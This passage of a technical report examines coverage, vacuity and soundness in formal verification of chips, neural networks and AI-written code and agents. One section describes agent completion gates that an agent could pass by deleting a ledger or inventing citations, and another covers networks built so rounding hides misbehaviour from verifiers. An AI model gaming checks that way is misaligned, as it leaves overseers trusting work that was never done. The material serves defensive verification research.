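In *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage*, Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi describe a similar case. A controller may stay in one of its states for at most three clock cycles, but a design error lets it stay longer. The engineers have proved only that two outputs are never on together. Code coverage is 100% in simulation, and the proof core also covers all the code. Mutation coverage reveals the gap because some deliberately inserted errors go undetected.

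Eslinger and colleagues also show how easily an engineer can close a coverage gap without checking any requirement. If simulation has covered all but one line of a design, the engineer can write a property that merely restates that line. The formal tool will prove it, and the merged report will reach 100%. They recommend keeping simulation and formal results separate, since each can hide holes in the other.

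A test on software gives some idea of how often full coverage hides a weak specification. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) measured proof coverage on 252 verified programs that language models had written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. People had already judged whether each program's postconditions captured what the program was meant to do. The tool rated postconditions as strong if the proofs used all of them and every line of the program's body.

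The tool rated 205 sets of postconditions as strong, and the human judges agreed on 184 of them (90%). They had judged the other 21 to be weak, even though those sets had full coverage. The tool rated 13 sets as weak, and the judges agreed on all of them. For these programs, a gap in coverage was reliable evidence of a problem, but most of the weak sets (21 of 34) had no gap.

### How a sign-off works

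Teams at Intel and Google have described their procedures at DVCon, a conference for verification engineers. Li and colleagues start with a plan that specifies which inputs the design may receive, what it must do, and in which situations the tool must have checked that behaviour. A situation does not count as covered if the corresponding property fails or if its proof is too shallow.

Intel's team can sign off a design when it meets four conditions:

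1. The tool has reached every listed situation, and no property failed on the way.
2. Every part of the design is reachable and lies in the cone of influence of some property, apart from waived items such as dead code.
3. Every property has a full proof or a sufficiently deep bounded proof.
4. The assumptions about inputs do not conflict.

The second condition uses the most lenient of the three measures. The press would meet it with just the door and lamp properties, although neither checks that the motor stops when it is hot. The team also reviews proof cores but does not require them to cover everything, because that is hard to achieve when some proofs are bounded.

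Reviewing the gaps was still worthwhile. On a circuit that executes short sequences of instructions, the team wrote 670 properties and fully proved 95% of them. This work exposed about 80% of the 32 bugs they eventually found. The engineers found the other 20%, about six bugs, only when they investigated gaps in coverage and discovered missing properties and assumptions that were too strong.

Chang and Hsu, in *Formal Sign-off Methodology for IP Blocks*, describe a stricter review at Google. Engineers first look for assumptions that exclude legitimate inputs. They then examine the cone of influence, the proof core and mutation coverage, and finally the depth of any bounded proofs. Chang and Hsu consider the cone of influence generally too inaccurate to base a decision on, though it takes little computation to check. Mutation takes so much computation that the team runs it only at major milestones.

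The formal verification method was tried on a controller that passes requests between two parts of a chip. A simulation team had spent four weeks writing 3,367 lines of test code and had reached its coverage targets, yet design reviews kept finding problems. Setting up formal verification took four days and 368 lines. It found two bugs on the first day and two more after the coverage review led the engineers to add properties and correct assumptions, and later runs found no others.

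### Waivers and the denominator

When a register, input or output is uncovered, Google's engineers decide whether to treat it as a bug, remove it, write another property, or waive the gap. They may also waive an assumption that deliberately restricts the inputs, for instance when they split a proof into cases. That is safe only if they prove the other cases too.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Chang and Hsu say who has to approve a waiver. If nobody outside the team reviews the waivers, the engineers who need the coverage figure to reach 100% also decide which gaps don't count.

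Tools can automatically leave items out of the total when they calculate coverage. FVM is an open-source tool, and its *Coverage metrics in formal verification* defines the sign-off figure as the percentage of reachable items that the properties observe. If a design has 1,000 items, 100 of them are unreachable, and the properties observe 810, the figure is 90% (810 of 900) instead of 81% (810 of 1,000).

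Leaving out dead code is reasonable, but an item may be unreachable only because an assumption is too strong. If a mistaken assumption makes another 50 unobserved items unreachable, they are left out of the count and the figure rises to 810 out of 850, or 95%, although the verification has got worse. FVM does not yet measure how much the assumptions restrict the design. A reader of a sign-off report therefore needs the number of excluded items and the reason for each exclusion, as well as the percentage.

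### What the industry's record shows

Sign-off is imperfect, since most chips need a redesign after the first ones are manufactured. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), conducted with Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 people, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on chips that can be reprogrammed after manufacture. Only 5% of the custom-chip group reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. Siemens EDA reported 14.4% for 2024.

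Five per cent of 320 is only 16 people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but first-attempt success was clearly rare among those surveyed. The decline is harder to interpret. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the company changed how it recruited participants in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable. The 2024 and 2026 surveys supposedly used the same method. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from several industry lists, the approach the later document says the company had abandoned by then. Some questions in 2024 also had many missing answers.

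Many of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex. Participants' chips needed new versions for many reasons, including errors in logic, firmware, power, timing and security. Harry Foster, who presented the results for Siemens EDA, warns that they do not establish a single cause.

Siemens EDA also sells verification tools, so it benefits if customers think their current methods are failing. In *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, Flaherty quotes a Siemens EDA vice-president calling the fall to 14% in 2024 "a very big problem". The same article covers the company's new verification tools. The figures may still be right, but the company's commercial interest is a reason to want confirmation from another source.

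The main limitation of the published results is that they do not compare projects that met their coverage targets with projects that did not, so they can't show whether coverage prevents redesigns, or how many. They do show that a chip can finish verification and still not work, because some chips need redesigns and manufacturers rarely build one that has not been through sign-off. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* acknowledges that a product can fail after coverage has closed and the formal properties have passed, because of interactions between parts that different teams verified separately.

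### Intel's Core i7 execution engine

Kaivola and colleagues describe in more detail how Intel verified its Core i7 execution engine, which carries out more than 2,700 different low-level instructions. For this part of the chip, Intel made formal proof the main method of verification and dropped coverage-driven testing entirely. The engineers still used simulation for early checks and some stress tests. The project took about 20 person-years, with a team about the size of an ordinary testing team or slightly larger.

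Three bugs reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any of the processor's major parts:

- A signal was wrong when one unit passed certain data directly to another. The specification had left the signal's value open in that case.
- Two simultaneous messages could overwrite each other. The engineers had not finished the proof for that circuit before the design went to manufacture.
- The chip reported the wrong type of memory error. The execution engine followed its agreed protocol with the memory system correctly, but the protocol itself was wrong.

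Full-chip simulation caught two more bugs that the formal work had missed, one because of an outdated specification and the other because of another unfinished proof. None of the five bugs was missed because the tool had proved something false.

Mutation coverage might have exposed the first bug, because a tool could have changed the unspecified signal without making any property fail. But no coverage measure applied to the execution engine alone could have found the third bug, because the engine did what its specification required.

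The result shows that proof can replace coverage-driven testing on a large commercial design, but not that proof would do better everywhere. Kaivola and colleagues do not give bug counts for the other parts of the processor, which differ in size and difficulty. Their methods suited arithmetic circuits especially well, and they could reuse specifications and proof strategies from several earlier processors. They also checked every assumption about the engine's inputs automatically during full-chip simulation, which led them to correct many of the assumptions.

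### What carries over to neural networks

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the program multiplies the same matrices for every input and one test runs nearly every line. Cone-of-influence coverage is no better. In a fully connected network every weight feeds into every output, so any property that involves an output counts as covering the whole network.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. They reasoned that units left inactive during testing might contain unexamined behaviour.

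In the three-unit toy network from the start of this report, a test at 0.5 turns on all three units, so neuron coverage is 100%, but the output is a harmless 0 and the test misses the defect. A test at 0.424 exposes the defect but turns on only the first unit, so its coverage on its own is 33%. The defect depends on a combination of active and inactive units, and testing every combination is infeasible even for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu.

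Experiments on larger networks have also produced evidence against neuron coverage as a measure of test quality. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified algorithms that search for misclassified images so that the images would also activate more units. The resulting tests had higher neuron coverage but found fewer defects. The images also looked less natural, and the networks' predictions were concentrated in fewer classes.

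In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison and extended it to a larger network and higher-resolution images. Searches guided by coverage were again less effective than searches that used the network's gradients, which indicate how each small change to an image affects the output. A high neuron coverage score is therefore poor evidence that a network has been well tested.

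A proof core makes more sense for a network, at least in theory. In the toy network, suppose a unit may output any number from 0 upwards instead of its correct value. For inputs from 0 to 0.4, the proof that the output stays below 0.5 doesn't need the second unit, because that unit can only lower the output. For inputs from 0.5 to 1, the proof needs all three units. Together, the proofs on the nine certified slices therefore use every unit, and core coverage is 100%, but the network fails in the tenth slice. Core coverage could not replace the share of inputs on which the property has been proved.

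*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* comes closest to providing a working tool. Its method searches for the smallest set of units whose on or off states are enough for a proof. This simplifies the precondition, but it doesn't identify weights that could be wrong without affecting the result.

Mutation tools do exist for neural networks. *DeepMutation* (2018) evaluates a set of tests by altering the training data, the training program or the trained network and checking whether the tests detect the change. To evaluate a set of proved properties in the same way, engineers would have to rerun the verifier on every altered network. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights between its layers, so changing one weight at a time and checking a single property each time would take about nine days at one minute per run.

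Even with unlimited computing power, the results would be hard to use for a neural network. If no property depends on a line of a chip's code, an engineer can look up what the line is for and write the missing property. Nobody assigned a purpose to the individual weights in a network, so an engineer who finds an uncovered weight can't tell from it which property is missing. The chip measures are still useful for the ordinary code around a network, such as the logic that switches to a backup controller when the sensor readings leave the certified region.

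## Can a proof pass without checking anything that matters?

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. Suppose engineers want to prove that the arbiter eventually grants every request, but a wiring mistake holds the request signal at 0. No request ever occurs, so the arbiter never fails to grant one, and the verifier reports a full proof. The verifier would report the same result for an arbiter with no grant circuit.

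A proof passes vacuously when the property holds only because the situation it describes never arises, or because part of the property has no effect on the result. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) restates a general definition given in 1997 by Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa: a property φ is vacuous in one of its parts ψ if replacing ψ with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. Beer and colleagues covered a limited class of properties. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a much larger class in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, checking whether each part of a property affects the verdict.

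### Replacing a part and verifying again

"Any other formula" allows infinitely many replacements, but if the part occurs only once in the property, the engineer needs to test only one. That replacement is whichever constant, true or false, makes the property hardest to satisfy. If the property still holds, it would hold under every other replacement.

For the arbiter, the property is "whenever there is a request, a grant eventually follows", and the check has four steps:

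1. Verify the original property. It passes.
2. Replace "a grant eventually follows" with "false". The new property is "whenever there is a request, false", which holds only if there is never a request.
3. Verify the new property. If it passes, the original passed vacuously. If it fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is a run containing a request.
4. Inspect that run. The original property holds, so a grant must follow the request. Kupferman and Vardi call this an interesting witness, a run that satisfies the property and in which the condition does occur.

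The engineer can also replace "there is a request" with "true". The new property is that a grant always follows eventually, and it passes if the arbiter issues a grant every fourth cycle regardless of requests. The original property is then vacuous too, even though every request is followed by a grant.

A vacuity check changes only the property, while mutation coverage changes only the design. Purandare and Somenzi found in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that even a thorough vacuity check adds very little to verification time.

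But one witness run is weak evidence. Li and colleagues, the Intel team, found that each witness their tools generate automatically shows a single behaviour, usually not the one the engineers most want to see. For example, a run with one request doesn't test what happens when two requests arrive together.

### How often it happens, and whether it matters

In IBM's experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote this observation from Beer and colleagues, and later work on vacuity often repeats it. The figure comes from first runs at one company in the 1990s, so it doesn't estimate how many vacuous passes remain at sign-off.

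Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) argued that a vacuity check should accompany every verification run. When a property like the arbiter's fails, the tool returns a counterexample that an engineer can inspect, but when it passes, the tool may return only the verdict, so nobody would notice that the requests were missing.

One objection is that some vacuity is harmless. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, report that users regard some vacuity results as meaningless, and propose ranking the results by importance. For example, the workshop press from the previous section has two locks that keep the motor off while the door is open. An engineer adds the property "if the motor runs while the door is open, the lamp is on". Replacing "the lamp is on" with "false" leaves the property true, because the motor never runs with the door open. The lamp is there in case the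 locks fail, so nobody needs to change the design.

Even so, the proof provides no evidence about the lamp, because it would still pass if the lamp had no wire. To check the lamp, the engineer can let both locks output anything and verify again. The motor can now run with the door open, but only if someone presses the button, which also turns on the lamp. The property passes again, and this time the proof depends on the lamp's circuit.

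The engineer could have predicted the vacuous pass before anyone drew the circuit, because any press that meets the requirement "the motor never runs while the door is open" automatically meets the lamp requirement. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies how to check a specification for this kind of vacuity before a system exists.

Another objection is that researchers disagree about the definition of vacuity. The problem arises when the replaced part occurs more than once in the property. For example, the property might be "if the light is on now, it will be on at the next step", for a light that is always on. If the model contains only the light, any statement about it is either permanently true or permanently false. The property therefore holds whatever statement replaces "the light is on" in both places, so it is vacuous under Beer and colleagues' definition. If the model also contains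 an unrelated clock signal that alternates between high and low, the property fails when "the clock is high" is used in both places. It is then no longer vacuous, although nothing about the light has changed.

Armoni and colleagues proposed letting the replacement be any pattern of true and false over time, whether or not a signal in the model follows it, so the clock makes no difference. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that this definition has a similar weakness for properties about the different ways a run could continue, and proposed a third definition. All three agree on the arbiter, because each part of its property occurs only once and the property concerns single runs.

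### Assumptions that exclude too much

Engineers usually prove a property under assumptions about the inputs. If the assumptions contradict each other, no run satisfies them and every property passes. The contradiction may appear only after several steps. Suppose engineers assume that a sender transmits in every cycle from the second onwards, and also that it never transmits in two consecutive cycles. It transmits in the second cycle, so in the third it must transmit under the first assumption and must not under the second. No run can continue past the second cycle, so the verifier would prove both that a buffer is full in the fifth cycle and that it is empty.

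A tool can find such a contradiction by searching for a reachable state in which no next input is legal. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) includes this search among its checks for properties that language models write.

Assumptions can be consistent and still exclude inputs that the real system receives, which is called over-constraint. In Shashank's experiments, a language model writing properties for a queue took a usage rule from the specification, "the producer shall not push while full", and turned it into an assumption. The search for a contradiction found none, because a producer can always obey the rule by waiting. But under this assumption data never arrives at a full queue, so a requirement about what happens in that case never applies. The vacuity check proved two of the model's properties vacuous.

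Reachability checks can expose over-constraint. The engineer asks the tool to reach every branch and statement of the design under the assumptions. If the tool can't reach the code that handles a full queue, some assumption may have excluded it. Li and colleagues found more complicated cases where several assumptions interacted and this check alone did not reveal the problem. This is partly why they list situations for the tool to reach, which could include "the queue is full and a reset arrives". Where a simulation exists, they also try to confirm the assumptions against it, because an assumption is too strong if a legitimate simulated run breaks it.

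An assumption like the producer's rule is reasonable if someone proves that the producer obeys it. Otherwise the proof applies to a better-behaved environment than the real one.

### Empty specifications for neural networks

A chip's design determines which states it can reach, so a tool can work out whether a condition ever arises. A neural network accepts any list of numbers of the right length, and its weights don't show which lists a sensor will produce. Some of the checks used for chips therefore need a substitute for neural networks.

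Suppose the braking controller receives two inputs, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the angle that vehicle takes up in the camera's view. A verifier proves that the controller brakes whenever the gap is under 10 metres and the angle is under 4°. An input of 8 metres and 3° meets this precondition, so an ordinary witness check succeeds. But even a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide takes up 4.6° at 10 metres, and more when it is closer, so only a faulty sensor would produce a reading that meets the precondition.

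The engineers should search recorded data for a reading that meets the precondition. If none of 10,000 independent readings does, the precondition probably holds in less than 0.03% of use. The neighbourhoods of training digits that contained no test digits had a milder version of this problem, because images could exist there but new ones rarely turn up.

A property can also be too easy to satisfy because of what it requires. Local robustness, as usually defined, requires every input within a distance ε of x to get the same answer as x (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*). A network that answers "1" to every picture satisfies this for all 10,000 MNIST test images and for any ε, but it labels only 1,135 of them correctly. Requiring the correct label as well, as certified accuracy does, lowers the network's score from 100% to 11.35%.

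The replacement test detects the same fault. The engineer removes "within a distance ε" and checks whether the answer is the same for every possible image. If it is, ε had no effect on the original proof.

An ε can be too small to matter. Most image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.0039. With ε = 0.001, the neighbourhood contains infinitely many points, but the original is the only image in it that such a file can store. For these files, the proof shows no more than a test of the original image would. Engineers can catch this by comparing ε with the rounding step and with the noise the sensor adds.

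For chip verification, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and could be strengthened without failing. Taken literally, that definition would flag almost every robustness proof for a neural network, because the network's output usually stays the same slightly beyond the ε chosen for the proof.

A proof may require the wrong answer in part of the region it covers. Suppose the controller should brake at gaps under 10 metres and not above. Engineers take a recorded gap of 9 metres, labelled "brake", and verify that the answer stays the same within 3 metres. The proof covers gaps from 6 to 12 metres, so it certifies needless braking between 10 and 12 metres. If they also require the answer to stay the same within 3 metres of a 13-metre gap labelled "don't brake", that property covers gaps from 10 to 16 metres. The two properties conflict between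 10 and 12 metres, so no controller can satisfy both. Engineers can find such conflicts by looking for differently labelled examples that lie within twice the verified distance of each other, which is 6 metres here.

Afzal and colleagues measured how often this kind of mismatch affects refutations. They checked whether the network's new answer was reasonable in counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found. For example, one altered picture of a 0 also looked like a 6, and the network answered 6. Nine other classifiers voted on each altered MNIST digit, and 13 voted on each CIFAR-10 photograph. The researchers accepted any label that roughly 30% of the classifiers chose.

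For one MNIST network, the vote classified 48 of 695 counterexamples as false alarms (6.9%). The researchers then checked the images by hand and reclassified some in each direction, which raised the total to 79 (11.4%). The paper gives this percentage as 12.86%, but its figure of 88.63% for genuine failures agrees with 11.4%. For one CIFAR-10 network, the vote found 12 false alarms among 615 counterexamples (2.0%), and the manual check found 35 (5.7%).

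They then changed the property to allow any label that the other classifiers had assigned to the original picture. On the same MNIST network, manual checking found that false alarms fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples. The number of verified pictures rose from 294 to 307, but the 13 extra proofs are only as reliable as the labels those classifiers assigned.

The study did not examine the opposite mistake, in which a verifier proves that a network keeps its label on an image that has come to look like something else. But the same definition causes both mistakes. If a neighbourhood contains an image that clearly looks like a 6, a network that passes verification for the label 0 must misclassify that image.

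| Fault in the specification | Check | Where the check comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No real input meets the precondition | Look for a witness in recorded data | Inferred from witness runs for chips |
| The network always gives the same answer | Require the correct label as well | Published: certified accuracy, and Afzal and colleagues |
| The network always gives the same answer | Remove the precondition and verify again | Inferred from the replacement test for chips |
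| ε is too small to matter | Compare ε with rounding and sensor noise | Inferred from reachability checks for chips |
| The required label is wrong in part of the region | Ask people or other classifiers to label images from the region | Published for counterexamples by Afzal and colleagues; inferred for certified regions |
| Two properties require different answers for the same input | Look for differently labelled examples within 2ε of each other | Inferred from conflict checks for chips |

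### Vacuity checks for AI-written code and agents

When a language model writes both a program and the properties used to check it, one misunderstanding can make both wrong in the same way. Shashank tested this on four hardware designs in which he had planted errors. For each design, two language models wrote properties from the specification without seeing the design or each other's work. Accepting every property that a verifier could prove would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%), while FCP, his set of checks, certified none.

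FCP tests for vacuity in two ways. It checks whether the condition that triggers a property can occur under the assumptions. It also tries to prove the property with no design present, so the outputs can take any value. If the proof still succeeds, the property places no restriction on the design.

These tests are only part of the method, and the experiment does not isolate their effect. Accepting a requirement only when both models' properties passed reduced the false certificates from 56 to 10. Removing the rest required comparing what the two sets of properties meant. The stricter rule also left more for people to review. On the correct designs, it accepted 31 of 104 sets of properties without review, while the simple rule accepted 92.

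Vacuity also affects checks on AI agents. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies gates, the programs that decide whether an agent has finished its task. The paper calls a gate vacuous if it passes when the work is absent or empty, since an agent could then finish by deleting the file. One gate checked that an account ledger balanced and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes, because 0 = 0 and there are no transactions without a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

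Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched a document for citations to the law reports on a reference list and checked each one. An invented citation to a report not on the list never matched the search, so the gate found no bad citations and passed the document.

The fix is to check first that the work exists. The repaired ledger gate has a list of the original transactions and fails if any is missing. This is stricter than requiring a non-empty ledger, because it also catches an agent that deletes only some of the rows.

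Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in the gates of their own catalogue of 69 agent tasks, all in code that had passed review. They attribute every one to vacuity, but their breakdown is more varied:

- 20 gates accepted defective work.
- 14 still accepted defective work after a partial repair.
- 11 reported that they could not run when they should have rejected the work.
- 2 rejected good work.

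Only the 34 cases in the first two groups were false passes. A separate search of the test suite found 14 tests that could pass without checking anything.

Their measurements had a similar fault. The researchers altered finished work in 233 ways to test the gates. In 84 cases the gate reported that it could not run, and those cases were left out of the denominator, so the rate of false passes looked perfect. The researchers corrected this and repaired the gates, which then accepted none of 209 defective files. But when they tried a new family of alterations on the same gates, the rate of false passes was 23.3%. One of their test sets contained no correct work, so they reported false rejections as "not measured" instead of zero.

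In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) tested a program that checks packages of evidence for published results. He deleted, one at a time, the 112 statements that could reject a package, and for 75 of them every test still passed. His method resembles mutation coverage more than Beer and colleagues' replacement test, and he notes that his use of "vacuous" differs from theirs. Like Bhardwaj and colleagues, Hill examined his own software, so their results show that these faults occur but not how common they are elsewhere.

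### How vacuous passes raise a coverage figure

Suppose engineers write 100 properties for a design and prove 60 of them. They then add 100 properties about situations that never arise, and all of these pass. The share of properties proved rises from 60% to 80% (160 of 200), but the engineers have learned nothing more about how the design behaves in the situations that do arise.

Measures based on the design can rise too. Adding the vacuous lamp property to the door property raises cone-of-influence coverage of the press from 80% to 100%, since the new property mentions the lamp. Proof-core coverage stays at 40% because the proof never uses the lamp's circuit, and mutation coverage stays at 20% because no change to the lamp makes a property fail.

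For an image classifier, a tiny ε has the same effect. The first CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table labels 8,354 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, and a verifier proved 6,604 of them robust at ε = 2/255. Suppose the engineers add a second question for each photograph, with ε = 0.1/255, and the verifier proves all 8,354 correctly labelled ones. This raises the share of questions proved from 66.0% to 74.8% (14,958 of 20,000). An image file with whole-number colour values cannot contain a change that small, so for such files the extra proofs add nothing to what the engineers learned by running the network once on each photograph.

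## Does the certificate hold for the system that is deployed?

Most verifiers analyse a neural network as a function on real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The deployed program stores each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 32, and rounds the result of almost every operation. A proof about the function covers the program only if rounding can't change whether the proven property holds.

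The usual number formats are called floating point because they keep a fixed number of significant digits wherever the point falls. The 64-bit format can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that it can store only even ones. Adding the same three numbers from left to right in two different orders then gives two answers:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first sum, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so the 1 is lost. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. The same problem starts at 2²⁴ in the 32-bit format, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64 bits.

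Each unit of a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once, and on some systems it changes from one run to the next.

Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use inside their units, never decreases as x grows if computed exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at x ≈ 15.0000029 it is about 0.9374999. The denominator should be 16.0000029 but rounds up to 16.0000038, which outweighs the increase in the numerator.

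### Sound for the model, unsound for the program

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, separate two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. If the program may add numbers in any order, then for some inputs and some order of the verifier's own calculation, the bounds contain the exact sum but leave out a result the program can return.

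In the two sums above, for example, a verifier that calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 never has to round, so it reports 1 as both the lower and upper bound. A program that adds in the other order returns 0. The theorem applies to most current verifiers because, on a plain sum, their methods reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

If the program always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules is practically sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find them, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

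They also tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on five altered versions of a classifier for handwritten digits. Each altered network behaves normally under some kinds of arithmetic and misclassifies almost everything under others, so its accuracy is either 98.11% or 0.11%. In two of the networks the switch depends on the number format, and in the other three on the order of addition. A verifier passed if it did not certify any of the first 100 test images.

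All ten configurations passed the easiest of the three order tests. Six failed the second, and Szász and colleagues say the other four passed by luck, for instance because those tools compute wider bounds. All ten failed the hardest order test and the number-format test.

The failure on the hardest order test is partly hypothetical, since the researchers tried eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size and none triggered the hidden behaviour. The number-format result is more worrying because switching between 32 and 64 bits is enough to trigger the behaviour. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to produce false proofs from two verifiers.

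### When nobody has tampered with the network

Those networks were built to deceive, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examines ordinary ones, using a certifier based on a Lipschitz constant. The constant, L, limits how fast the winning class's lead over a rival can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than L × ε, no change of size ε can overturn the answer. With a lead of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, which leaves a margin of at least 0.5. Rounding errors can make the certificate false only if they use up that 0.5 plus any amount by which L × ε overstates how much the lead can shrink.

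Murray looked for false certificates on three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. He searched right beside the boundary between two classes and stopped after finding 30 for each network. These certificates covered changes of at most 0.000002, while the standard values of ε for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3. He then searched near every test image certified at the standard ε, about 22,500 in all, for an image that the program classified differently, and found none. The search can miss counterexamples, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters for ordinary networks of this kind.

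Next he altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger, which lowered the networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 handwritten digits, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On the two harder image collections, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates (2.5% and 7.9% of those issued). The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not analyze rounding errors.

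An engineer can therefore reasonably treat the gap as minor for a small network they trained themselves and run in 32 bits, but not for one whose weights they downloaded from a stranger. Shorter number formats also widen the gap for networks that nobody has tampered with. In 16-bit arithmetic, the false certificates beside the boundary involved changes of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic.

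Murray's own certifier closes the gap by computing a limit E on how far rounding can move the lead, anywhere within ε of the input, and requiring the lead to exceed L × ε + E. It rejected every false certificate he had found. On five of six networks, the share of test inputs certified fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 classifier, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, but running the network in 64 bits as well to measure the actual rounding error raised it to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier certified nothing because E was too large.

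### Wrong answers from the verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the real-number model. Such an error is hard to notice when nobody can find a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for all of one benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample. The organisers later traced these results to a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and robust answers elsewhere, then discarded every planted point that strong attack algorithms could find. This left 206 properties that they knew to be false but that the attacks had failed to disprove. A verifier that reports a proof of any of them has a bug.

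Three tools "proved" some of the 206 false properties. NeuralSAT "proved" 10, as did the version of α,β-CROWN that splits on the state of the network's units. Marabou's 2023 version "proved" 29, although its 2024 version, which supports fewer types of network, "proved" none. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library they both used, which made an unjustified assumption about layers that average neighbouring pixels and gave no warning when the assumption was false. Checking one tool's proof with the other would therefore not have caught these errors. The library's developers have since fixed it.

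The competition's records show how often the organisers caught a mistake. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) scores the results twice. One scoring accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property exactly, and the other also accepts near misses of up to 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the 2026 counts from Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool did not take part.

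| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, near misses accepted | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. The counts may also be too low, because the organisers can mark a proof wrong only if some tool finds a counterexample.

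Accepting near-miss counterexamples in 2025 added 433 errors, all cases where a tool had answered that a property holds. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, gave 382 of these answers. The organisers had considered a tolerance because the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so it might violate the property on the tool's machine but not on theirs.

A tolerance can also allow a tool to refute a true property. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 1, and the highest output the network can produce is 0.99995. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the input that produces 0.99995 counts as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the judges could accept both answers.

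Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. The organisers run each submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment, and the input must meet the precondition exactly. If the output breaks the postcondition exactly, the property counts as refuted. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers can't use its answer to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They acknowledge that this run also involves rounding, so a borderline case could still give a different result on another system.

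### Checking the proof, the certifier or the program

One way to rely less on a complicated verifier is to have it write out a proof that a much smaller program can check. Take the earlier example where y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂, with x₁ at most 1. To prove that z stays below 3, the verifier could supply the instruction "add the first two equations". The checker adds them, gets z = 2x₁, and confirms that this is at most 2. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the right combination. A real proof needs an argument like this for every piece the verifier split the problem into.

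Proof-producing verifiers exist, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each is tied to a particular tool and can't check the results of most others. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal. A checked proof about real numbers also doesn't solve the rounding problem.

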